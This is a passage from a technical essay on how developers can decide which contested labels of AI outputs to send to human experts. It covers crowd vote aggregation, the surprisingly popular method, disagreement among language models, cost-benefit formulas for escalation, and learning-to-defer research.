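Experts would settle the first item and split over the second, but a small number of lay votes can hardly distinguish the two. If both kinds are equally common, a 5–5 vote lowers the chance that an item is the clearer kind only from 50% to 45%. Identifying an item's kind correctly 95% of the time would take more than 300 lay votes. With that many votes, the lay majority would almost certainly label the clearer item correctly, so the developer would no longer need the expert.

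In practice the abilities, clarities and correct labels are all unknown, so the method estimates them from the votes. It starts with guesses about ability and clarity, calculates how probable each label is, adjusts the guesses to fit those probabilities, and repeats. This resembles the item response theory that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, but it doesn't need an answer key.

Whitehill and his co-authors tested the method on 160 photographs of smiles. Crowd workers judged whether each was a smile of enjoyment, which tightens a muscle around the eyes. The method's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and a majority vote matched on 72%. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

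This test checked the labels, but not whether the estimated clarity predicts where experts will agree. Lay votes alone aren't enough to predict this, because the formula depends only on the product *ab*, so doubling every ability and halving every clarity would leave the expected votes unchanged. An analyst therefore can't predict how an expert would do on the crowd's items until some experts have labelled a few of them.

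The model also assumes that each item has one true label. It would give very low clarity to Item B, because clinicians split evenly, and to a factual question that no clinician could answer but research might settle. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) instead models each item as having its own mix of labels. A rater draws a personal judgement from this mix and then reports it, sometimes wrongly, so even raters who make no errors can disagree. But a 5–5 vote on one item is equally consistent with careful raters who judge differently and ignorant raters who guess.

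*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that, with more than two labels, the model also treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which is rarely realistic.

### When most raters share a mistake

In the formula, anyone with positive ability is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, so it cannot represent a popular misconception. For example, most people who are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, and they outvote the minority who know it is Harrisburg.

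*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to recover what such a minority knows. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

For example, the ten lay raters split 5–5 over Item A. Suppose the five who say "safe" haven't heard of any interaction and expect 80% of people to say "safe". The five who say "unsafe" remember a warning but doubt that many others have seen it, so they expect 60% to say "safe". On average, the raters predict 70% for "safe" and 30% for "unsafe". "Unsafe" actually gets 50% of the vote, so it is surprisingly popular and the method picks it.

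To see why this works, suppose that 50% of lay raters would say "safe" if the medicines interact and 90% would if they don't. Raters know both figures but not which case is real. A rater who thinks the medicines interact with probability *q* expects the share of "safe" votes to be

50% × *q* + 90% × (1 − *q*)

The predicted share of "safe" answers is always between 50% and 90%. If the medicines do interact, the real share is 50%, so "unsafe" is more common than predicted. If they don't, the real share is 90%, so "safe" is more common than predicted. The raters in the example had a *q* of 0.25 or 0.75.

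Asking people how confident they are does not always reveal the right answer. Prelec and his co-authors describe two questions. On both, two-thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence and the rest answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right.

Across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, the one set answered by Mechanical Turk workers. The capitals suited the method because each question asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, and people who know that it isn't can guess that others will think it is. On most of the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction of others' answers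 was close to an even split, so people apparently had little idea what others would say.

The method does less well at forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had students predict the winners of 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular choice was right 51.4% of the time, and the majority choice 53.9%. Among the students who scored highest on a football quiz, the method did slightly better than the majority (60.2% against 59.0%), a difference of two or three games. For the 2018 US elections, it did worse than the majority among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%).

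So the method works only if some raters know the answer and also know that most people don't, and a small crowd may not include any such raters. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use predictions about other people's forecasts for a related purpose, to find the better forecasters without a record of their past performance.

The method can also select an answer when no answer is right. If raters underestimate how many others would put a parent's comfort first, "don't tell" becomes the surprisingly popular answer to Item B. That result would be no reason to expect clinicians to agree, because it would show that people misjudge one another's values.

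### The reasons raters give

Raters can also explain their labels. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a note written to add context to one social-media post also applied to another post. They disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs and settled all 48 by discussion. In 13 cases, an annotator had misread the post. In 14, they disagreed about whether the post made a factual claim. The other 21 involved ambiguity, interpretation or background knowledge.

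An expert might help when raters lack background knowledge but not when a post is ambiguous, so a form used to choose what to escalate should let raters mark "I don't know enough" separately from "this could mean two things". The first answer is a promising sign that an expert can help, since the crowd workers studied by Schaekermann and colleagues were more often wrong when they agreed on a label but thought an expert might see more. But raters who don't realise what they are missing won't give this reason, and they may be the majority on Item A.

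Half of the 48 disagreements came from two notes. When disputes cluster like this, one decision about the source may settle many items, and the person who set the task can often make it. Before labelling starts, Pradhan and colleagues have crowd workers search for examples that the instructions don't clearly cover. The requester labels some of these examples and adds them to the instructions, which can settle disputes without an expert.

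Asking raters to review their own reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, can also remove simple mistakes before a developer pays a specialist to correct them.

### Raters who dissent together

If the same few raters keep disagreeing with the majority in the same direction, they may know something the others don't, or they may share a value or a misconception. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that separates careless labels from the consistent views of a subgroup. In its simulations, smaller subgroups needed more labels per item. If a tenth of raters belong to the subgroup, three randomly chosen raters will include no one from it 73% of the time, compared with 21% for fifteen raters.

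To learn more about why a subgroup dissents, a developer could mix in questions with known answers. If the raters who call Item A unsafe also do much better than the rest on questions about established drug interactions, their dissent probably comes from knowledge. If they do no better, they may just be more cautious.

Some systems remove this evidence. *Minority Reports* (2025) found that both ambiguous images and differences in workers' skill predict disagreement with the majority, so a dissenting vote alone doesn't show why the worker disagreed. The paper's method predicts which workers will disagree with the majority and can cancel their assignments. In simulations, it cut repeated labels by 35% and almost perfectly reproduced the majority's labels. But when the majority is wrong, the method can't distinguish a worker who knows better from a careless one, and may cancel the most useful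 vote.

### Disagreement between language models

Developers can have several AI models label every item and then look for the items on which the models differ. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used these disagreements to direct the work of two education experts, who were classifying what tutors said in online mathematics lessons. The labels covered 29 types of move a tutor might use to guide a student, plus one for none of these. The experts had spent six months labelling transcripts and refining a codebook of rules.

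The researchers had six models from different companies apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new remarks. They selected 120 on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of these and gave reasons, without seeing the models' answers. This took just under three hours. Another model then used the labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. Finally, the six models applied each version to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled earlier.

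| Codebook | Accuracy, all labels | F1, the ten labels that most divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Rewritten by a model without the experts | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | 0.429 |
| Rewritten using the experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Rewritten using the experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 0.568 |

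The experts' judgements clearly helped, since the gain was largest where the models had disagreed most, and the model that worked without the experts achieved almost no gain. But the three hours of work would probably have achieved less without the preceding six months. "Accuracy" here means agreement with labels that the same two experts had already settled on. They also did the labelling task last, after two other exercises with the codebook.

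The experiment can't show how much the choice of remarks mattered, because none of the versions compared had experts label randomly chosen remarks. Pradhan and his co-authors made a similar comparison and found that crowd workers labelled images more accurately after seeing key ambiguous examples than after seeing random ones.

Each remark that divided the models also went to only one expert, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed on those remarks. The experts had written the rules too, so they could settle some disputes just by saying what they had meant.

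Agreement among models isn't a reliable sign that an item is easy either, since they may all make the same mistake. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the surprisingly popular method to panels of models by estimating how likely each model is to give a certain answer, given another model's answer. This can help only if at least some of the models don't make that mistake.

### Hard items and items that experts can settle

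Most of these signs show that an item is hard for the raters or models that tried it, but not whether an expert would settle it. Testing that would require comparing each sign with independent labels from several specialists, but most researchers have compared it with something else.

| Sign | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| Low estimated clarity | Known values in simulations; on real photographs, they checked only the labels |
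| A surprisingly popular answer | Known facts, market prices or later events |
| Raters say an expert might see more | Whether the label they agreed on was correct |
| A consistent group of dissenters | The true opinions in simulated data |
| Disagreement between models, in tutoring transcripts | Labels that two experts had agreed on after discussion |
| Disagreement between models, in political texts | Agreement among independent specialists |

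Only the last comparison tests whether a sign predicts expert agreement, and it found the opposite. The specialists in the study by Nakamura and colleagues agreed less on the texts that split the models. But the test was small and concerned coding rules. Disagreement between models over a drug interaction might be a better sign that a pharmacist could help, but nobody in these studies has checked.

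### Testing a small random sample

Until someone does, a developer can measure the share directly. They can sort the contested items into a few broad categories, such as drug interactions and advice to carers, draw a random sample from each, and have several experts label the sampled items independently.

If experts settle a share *s* of *n* sampled items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

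1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

If experts settle 35 of 50 sampled items, the estimated share they can settle is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. With 200 items, the margin would be 6 points. The formula for this margin fails when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If experts settle all 20 items in a sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true share could be as low as about 84%.

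Five experts can't establish for certain that an item is settled, though. As calculated earlier, they are unanimous on 77.4% of items like Item A and, by luck, on 6.3% of items like Item B. If *u* is the share of sampled items on which they are unanimous, then

*u* = 0.774*s* + 0.063(1 − *s*)

and therefore *s* = (*u* − 0.063) / 0.711. Suppose the five are unanimous on 27 of 50 items about drug interactions, or 54%. The estimated share of items like Item A is then 67%. The margin on *u* is 14 points, and dividing it by 0.711 gives a margin of 19 points on *s*.

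That is accurate enough to distinguish a category in which experts settle most items from one in which they settle few. It took 250 expert labels, so there can only be a few categories. Sampling only ten items per category would give a margin of about 43 points, which is nearly useless. The correction also assumes that every item is like either Item A or Item B. Items on which 80% of experts agree would fall in between, so the estimate would count each of them as partly settled.

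The same sample can test the signs that are easy to collect, if the developer records them before the experts start. Suppose that lay raters said they didn't know enough about 25 of the 50 items, and that the experts were unanimous on 20 of those but only 7 of the other 25. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the developer could start sending pharmacists the items that lay raters say they don't know enough about. If the developer tried several signs and kept the best, that sign's success would be partly luck, and a second random sample would show how much of the gap remained.

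## Deciding which ambiguous AI outputs to send to experts

A pilot sample gives the developer an estimate of how many contested items in a category experts can settle. Whether to send the rest of the category also depends on what a settled label is worth and what a review costs:

value of escalating an item = *s* × *G* − *C*

Here *s* is the chance that experts settle the item, *G* is the gain from a settled label and *C* is the cost of the review. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same principle to automatic systems, where asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the expert's fee.

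Suppose a developer has 1,000 contested AI outputs, of which 500 concern drug interactions and 500 give advice to carers. A panel of three experts can settle 80% of the drug interaction outputs and 10% of the carer advice outputs. A settled label is worth $50, and a panel review costs $20.

| What the developer sends | Cost of reviews | Items settled | Gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $20,000 | 450 | $22,500 | $2,500 |
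| Only drug interactions | $10,000 | 400 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Only advice to carers | $10,000 | 50 | $2,500 | −$7,500 |
| Nothing | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

At these prices, a category is worth sending if experts can settle more than 40% of it (20 / 50).

The 80% and 10% are the shares of items that experts can settle, not the rates at which three experts agree. If experts are evenly divided on the other 450 items of advice to carers, the panel will be unanimous on about 112 of them (a quarter) by chance. A developer who counts those as settled will record more than twice as many labels from chance agreement as from items experts can settle.

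The result also depends on how long the experts take. At $120 an hour, $20 pays for just over three minutes from each of three experts, which may be enough for a short answer about two medicines. If each expert needs ten minutes, the review costs $60, and even the drug interactions aren't worth sending.

### When a wrong label is costly

The gain from asking experts depends on what the developer would do without them. If the developer's own label would be wrong half the time, and a wrong label costs $100, having experts settle the label saves $50 on average.

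Suppose instead that a wrong label on advice to carers costs $1,000. The gain rises to $500, so each review of that advice is worth 0.1 × 500 − 20, or $30. A review of a drug interaction is still worth 0.8 × 50 − 20, or $20. The advice to carers should now be reviewed first, even though experts settle only one in ten of those items. Sending everything nets $25,000.

Higher stakes don't always increase the gain, though. A developer who would withhold the answer anyway gains nothing from asking an expert, as in the earlier example of Item A.

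If reviews differ in cost and the budget is fixed, the developer can rank items by value per dollar. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiplied the estimated chance that an answer was wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how serious the error was, then divided by the cost of review. They used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, planted errors in half of the answers, and set a budget for 144 reviews.

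Almost all the answers sent for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the full score. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with 102 of those selected by the full score. Ranking by risk alone therefore left 88% of wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by the full score left 72%.

The second ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because the easiest errors to correct, such as a wrong number, were often the least serious. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned each type of error a score for how correctable it was. The experiment shows how much these scores can change a review list, but a developer would still have to estimate them, for example from a pilot sample.

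### Three ways to misdirect reviews

A developer who treats every split vote as aleatoric and discards the items loses the $10,000 that the drug interactions were worth.

The opposite mistake is to send the most evenly split items first. If all 1,000 outputs have 5–5 votes, as Items A and B do, they all have the same entropy. With a budget for 500 reviews, the developer would in effect choose at random, sending about 250 from each category for a net value of $1,250.

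Neither approach finds the outputs on which the crowd is confidently wrong. If nine in ten lay raters accept a dangerous answer, the entropy of their ratings is low, so the answer never goes to an expert. An automatic judge that tends to agree with the crowd may not flag it either.

Panels of AI models have the same weakness, and discussion can make it worse. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel's majority was wrong on 24 items before its members debated. The vote was split on 16 of those, so a developer could have spotted them for review. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 items, and the vote was unanimous on all of them. A developer who uses disagreement to choose items for review should therefore measure it before the debate.

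*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes two checks for medical questions on which all the models agree. One measures how much their reasons differ, and the other looks for evidence against the shared answer and tests whether the models change their answers. These checks may find some suspicious answers, but the developer still needs a random sample to learn how many errors remain.

Some projects already take such samples. For *OMIBench* (2026), a test built from olympiad problems with several images, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5% of the items each week without knowing who had labelled them. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which a strong automatic judge checks a cheap one. The strong judge checks more often as signs of a problem build up, but never less often than a fixed minimum rate, because the cheap judge can't detect changes in its own behaviour.

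If experts find no errors in 300 randomly chosen uncontested outputs, the error rate is probably below 1%. If they find 12, it is about 4%. At a 4% error rate and $20 per review, checking the whole category is worthwhile only if correcting an error saves more than $500 ($20 / 0.04).

### A procedure in stages

The cheapest steps should come first, because they may settle an item without a specialist.

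| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for missing context | Whether raters agree once they have the same facts | Whether an expert could settle any remaining split |
| 2. Clarify the question | Whether raters agree once they apply the same rule | Whether the rule is a good one |
| 3. Ask one matching specialist | Whether there is a fact or source that others can check | Whether other specialists would agree |
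| 4. Add independent experts | How far specialists agree | Whether they share a mistake |
| 5. Stop and record the split | How these experts divided, and over what | Whether later evidence could settle it |

Checking for missing context is a sensible place to start, because physicians in HealthBench disagreed about twice as often when the user's message was unclear or incomplete. The right source depends on what is missing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that looking something up can't reveal what a user meant, while asking users for facts they may not know wastes a question. The developer should ask the family about Item B and consult a drug reference for Item A.

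For a dataset as a whole, *JUCAL* suggests collecting more labelled examples if the model's uncertainty is mostly epistemic, and measuring more about each item if it is mostly aleatoric. This advice depends on accurate estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, but in the experiments cited by Kirchhof and colleagues the two estimates were often almost identical.

Clarifying one rule can settle many items. When raters compare two AI answers, for example, they often disagree about length or format, and the developer can say which they want. An expert may also save more time by helping to write a rule than by labeling items individually, as the tutoring experts in the study by He and colleagues did.

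When a developer consults only one specialist, the best choice can depend on what information each candidate would be given. For example, a general pharmacist who has a patient's kidney results may be more useful than a kidney specialist who doesn't. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) therefore chooses the expert and the information together. The specialist should give a reason or a source as well as a label. If a lay rater can confirm the answer from the source, the developer may not need to ask anyone else.

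**More experts.** Without such a source, even two matching labels are weak evidence of the profession's view, but two conflicting labels can be enough reason to stop. Suppose half the contested items are like Item A and half are like Item B. Two experts disagree on 9.5% of items like A and 50% of items like B, so after a disagreement the chance that the item is like A is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.5), or 16%. If a settled label is worth $50, asking three more experts costs $20 and can gain at most $8 on average (16% of $50). If the label is worth $500, the possible gain is $80, and the developer should probably continue.

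When the experts remain split, the developer should keep each label and the reason for it. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist sorted disagreements between two annotators into different wordings of the same answer, mistakes too small to affect a clinical decision, conclusions that would lead to different treatment, and ambiguous questions or evidence. With such a record, a developer can ignore the differences in wording and return to the ambiguous questions if someone clarifies them.

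### Predicting when a second opinion is needed

A model that could predict expert disagreement would let a developer skip some of these stages. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict when experts would disagree about retinal photographs graded on the five-step scale for diabetic eye disease described earlier.

The obvious method is to train a model to predict the grades, then calculate how spread out its predictions are. Raghu and colleagues show why this overestimates disagreement when doctors know more than the model. They measure disagreement on a case as the chance that two doctors give different grades:

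*U* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is the share of doctors who choose grade *k*. Suppose two kinds of patient have identical photographs. Doctors who also see the patients' records all choose grade 1 for one kind and grade 3 for the other. If the two kinds are equally common, a model given only the photograph assigns grades 1 and 3 a probability of one half each, so *U* = 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. But the doctors agree about every patient. A model trained directly on how much doctors disagreed would learn the correct value, zero.

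In practice, the direct method did slightly better. It ranked a photograph with high disagreement above one with low disagreement 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the obvious method.

The researchers then tested the models on a small set of photographs that specialists had graded separately and afterwards discussed until they agreed. The models had to predict where the final grade would differ from the specialists' earlier majority. The direct method scored 81.0%, and the best alternative scored 79.0%. The direct method also ranked photographs by how far individual grades were from the final one, and did so about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

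This second test is closer to what a developer needs. In one example, every doctor gave the first photograph the lowest grade, but their grades for the second varied widely. After discussion, specialists gave both the lowest grade, settling the disagreement about the second. However, the discussions had to end in agreement, as in the study by Krause and colleagues.

Disagreement may be harder to predict for text. Borgohain and Mariathas, whose simple model barely predicted disagreement in HealthBench, also tried numerical representations of the full conversation, response and criterion. These did no better than guessing, with a score of 48.5%.

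### Finding errors and finding missing knowledge

Many systems try to predict whether an AI model is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for content moderation that combines a language model's probabilities, its stated confidence and a flag showing whether it lacked evidence or a clear policy. On about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, of which 150 were wrong, the system sent 148 to human reviewers. The published accuracy scores imply that about 105 of these (71%) were errors. A simpler score sent 331 decisions, of which about 35% were errors.

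The reported savings are too large. The paper reports that the cost fell from $127 without review to $38, but its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, by removing the error's cost and then subtracting it again. Since a review cost about 64% as much as an error, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. At 71%, the total cost falls by about 7%.

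The flags may be more useful than the savings. Bachar and colleagues send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and treat unclear policies as a reason to update the guidelines. Updating the guidelines addresses unclear policies, but a senior reviewer can't judge a case with a missing transcript any better than a junior one can.

Predicting errors is also different from finding uncertainty that more labels would reduce. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a method for finding this kind of uncertainty. An automatic judge first predicts how a pool of raters would split. The method counts this prediction as a certain number of earlier votes, adds the real votes, and calculates how much one more vote should reveal about the pool.

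For example, suppose the judge's prediction is an even split and counts as five votes. For an item with no real votes, the next vote should reveal roughly 0.13 bits about the pool. For an item with ten real votes split 5–5, it should reveal about 0.05 bits. Entropy is 1 bit for both, so ranking by entropy places them equally, even though another vote on the first item should be more informative.

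Lail tested this on ChaosNLI by sending the top tenth of items for another label. The method removed 15.0 units of error in the estimated vote shares, compared with 8.2 for ranking by entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the more complicated method had no clear advantage over this simpler one.

The labels in this test came from crowd workers, although the paper discusses experts. If the ten lay votes on Items A and B went into the method, it would treat both splits as well understood and send neither item to a specialist. To find items that pharmacists could settle, a developer would have to model the pharmacists' votes separately.

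Another result in the same paper is a reason not to rely on an automatic judge's stated confidence. The judge had to predict how often three-sided dice would land on each side. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice, but 15 when it had a detailed description and its predictions were almost perfect.

A ranking that works for one purpose may fail for another. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, found that when 10% of a classifier's decisions could be reviewed, ranking them by the disagreement among several models caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking them by the entropy of the models' average prediction. This is compatible with Lail's result because classifiers often make errors on ambiguous items, so a score that includes ambiguity can be good at finding errors even if it is bad at identifying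 items where further labels would be informative.

For the same reason, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that setting aside ambiguous cases lowers the error rate on the rest. A system can therefore look successful without identifying any missing knowledge.

### Routing to people, AI or a particular expert

HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025), chooses which comparisons of two AI answers people should label and which an AI should. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model (a model that scores answers as people would) will perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to choose a mixture. HyPER therefore estimates how useful human labels are for training, and they can be very useful even if people disagree about the comparison.

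In learning to defer, a system chooses between a model's answer and an expert's. The ideal rule uses the expert only if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case, so the model's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide. For example, the system should keep an answer the model gives with 55% confidence if the best available expert would be right half the time, but it should replace one given with 80% confidence if an expert would be right 95% of the time.

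Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that giving these systems more experts to choose from can make them worse. Standard training treats "ask expert 1", "ask expert 2" and so on as extra labels, and each added expert leaves less weight for the real labels. With eight experts who are each right 80% of the time, a real label with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 / (1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 0.12. The weights of the right and wrong labels then become harder to tell apart.

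Liu and colleagues changed the training so that only one correct expert counts for each example. On images labelled by real people, increasing the number of annotators from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with one standard method, but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with the new one. On a second set of images, however, the same version of the new method made more errors with eight annotators (2.0%) than with two (1.2%), though still fewer than the standard method (3.4%).

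Researchers have usually simulated the experts in these studies. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, instead used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A system that chose between them scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When it could also choose a radiologist who had seen the AI's suggestions, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

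The system reached 97.5% when it was given only which of 14 conditions the question was about, and adding the X-ray image didn't help. It had apparently learned which kind of reader was best for each condition, which is similar to sorting contested outputs into categories. But Sun and colleagues combined the radiologists' readings into one average reader, so the study can't show whether a system could match a case to a particular specialist.

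*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested such matching, and its method chose more suitable experts than random selection did. The researchers created the differences in skill by adding errors to real people's labels for photographs. Training is another obstacle, because the usual methods need every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks only some of the experts about each example.

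| System | What it tries to find | Relation to expert-resolvable items |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, first test | Cases on which doctors disagree | Difficulty only |
| Raghu and colleagues, second test | Cases where discussion changes the majority grade | Close, but every discussion ended in agreement |
| Bachar and colleagues | Decisions that the AI got wrong | Difficulty for the AI |
| Lail | Items where another vote would reveal most about the pool | Missing knowledge about how raters vote |
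| Park and colleagues | Errors that the evidence can correct | Close, but with planted errors and no human reviewers |
| HyPER | Comparisons where human labels improve training | Not a target |
| Liu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Cases where an expert is more likely to be right than the AI | Close, but assumes that every case has a correct label |

The assumption in the last row would cause trouble with Item B. If the training data recorded one clinician's advice as correct, a system could learn to send similar questions to clinicians who share that view, and their agreement with the recorded advice would look like skill.

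A developer could follow the approach of Raghu and colleagues and train a model to predict directly which items experts can resolve. The training data would be contested outputs from the pilot samples, each labeled with whether five independent specialists agreed. The poor results on HealthBench suggest that the text alone may not be enough, so the model should also receive the lay raters' reasons and the question's category.
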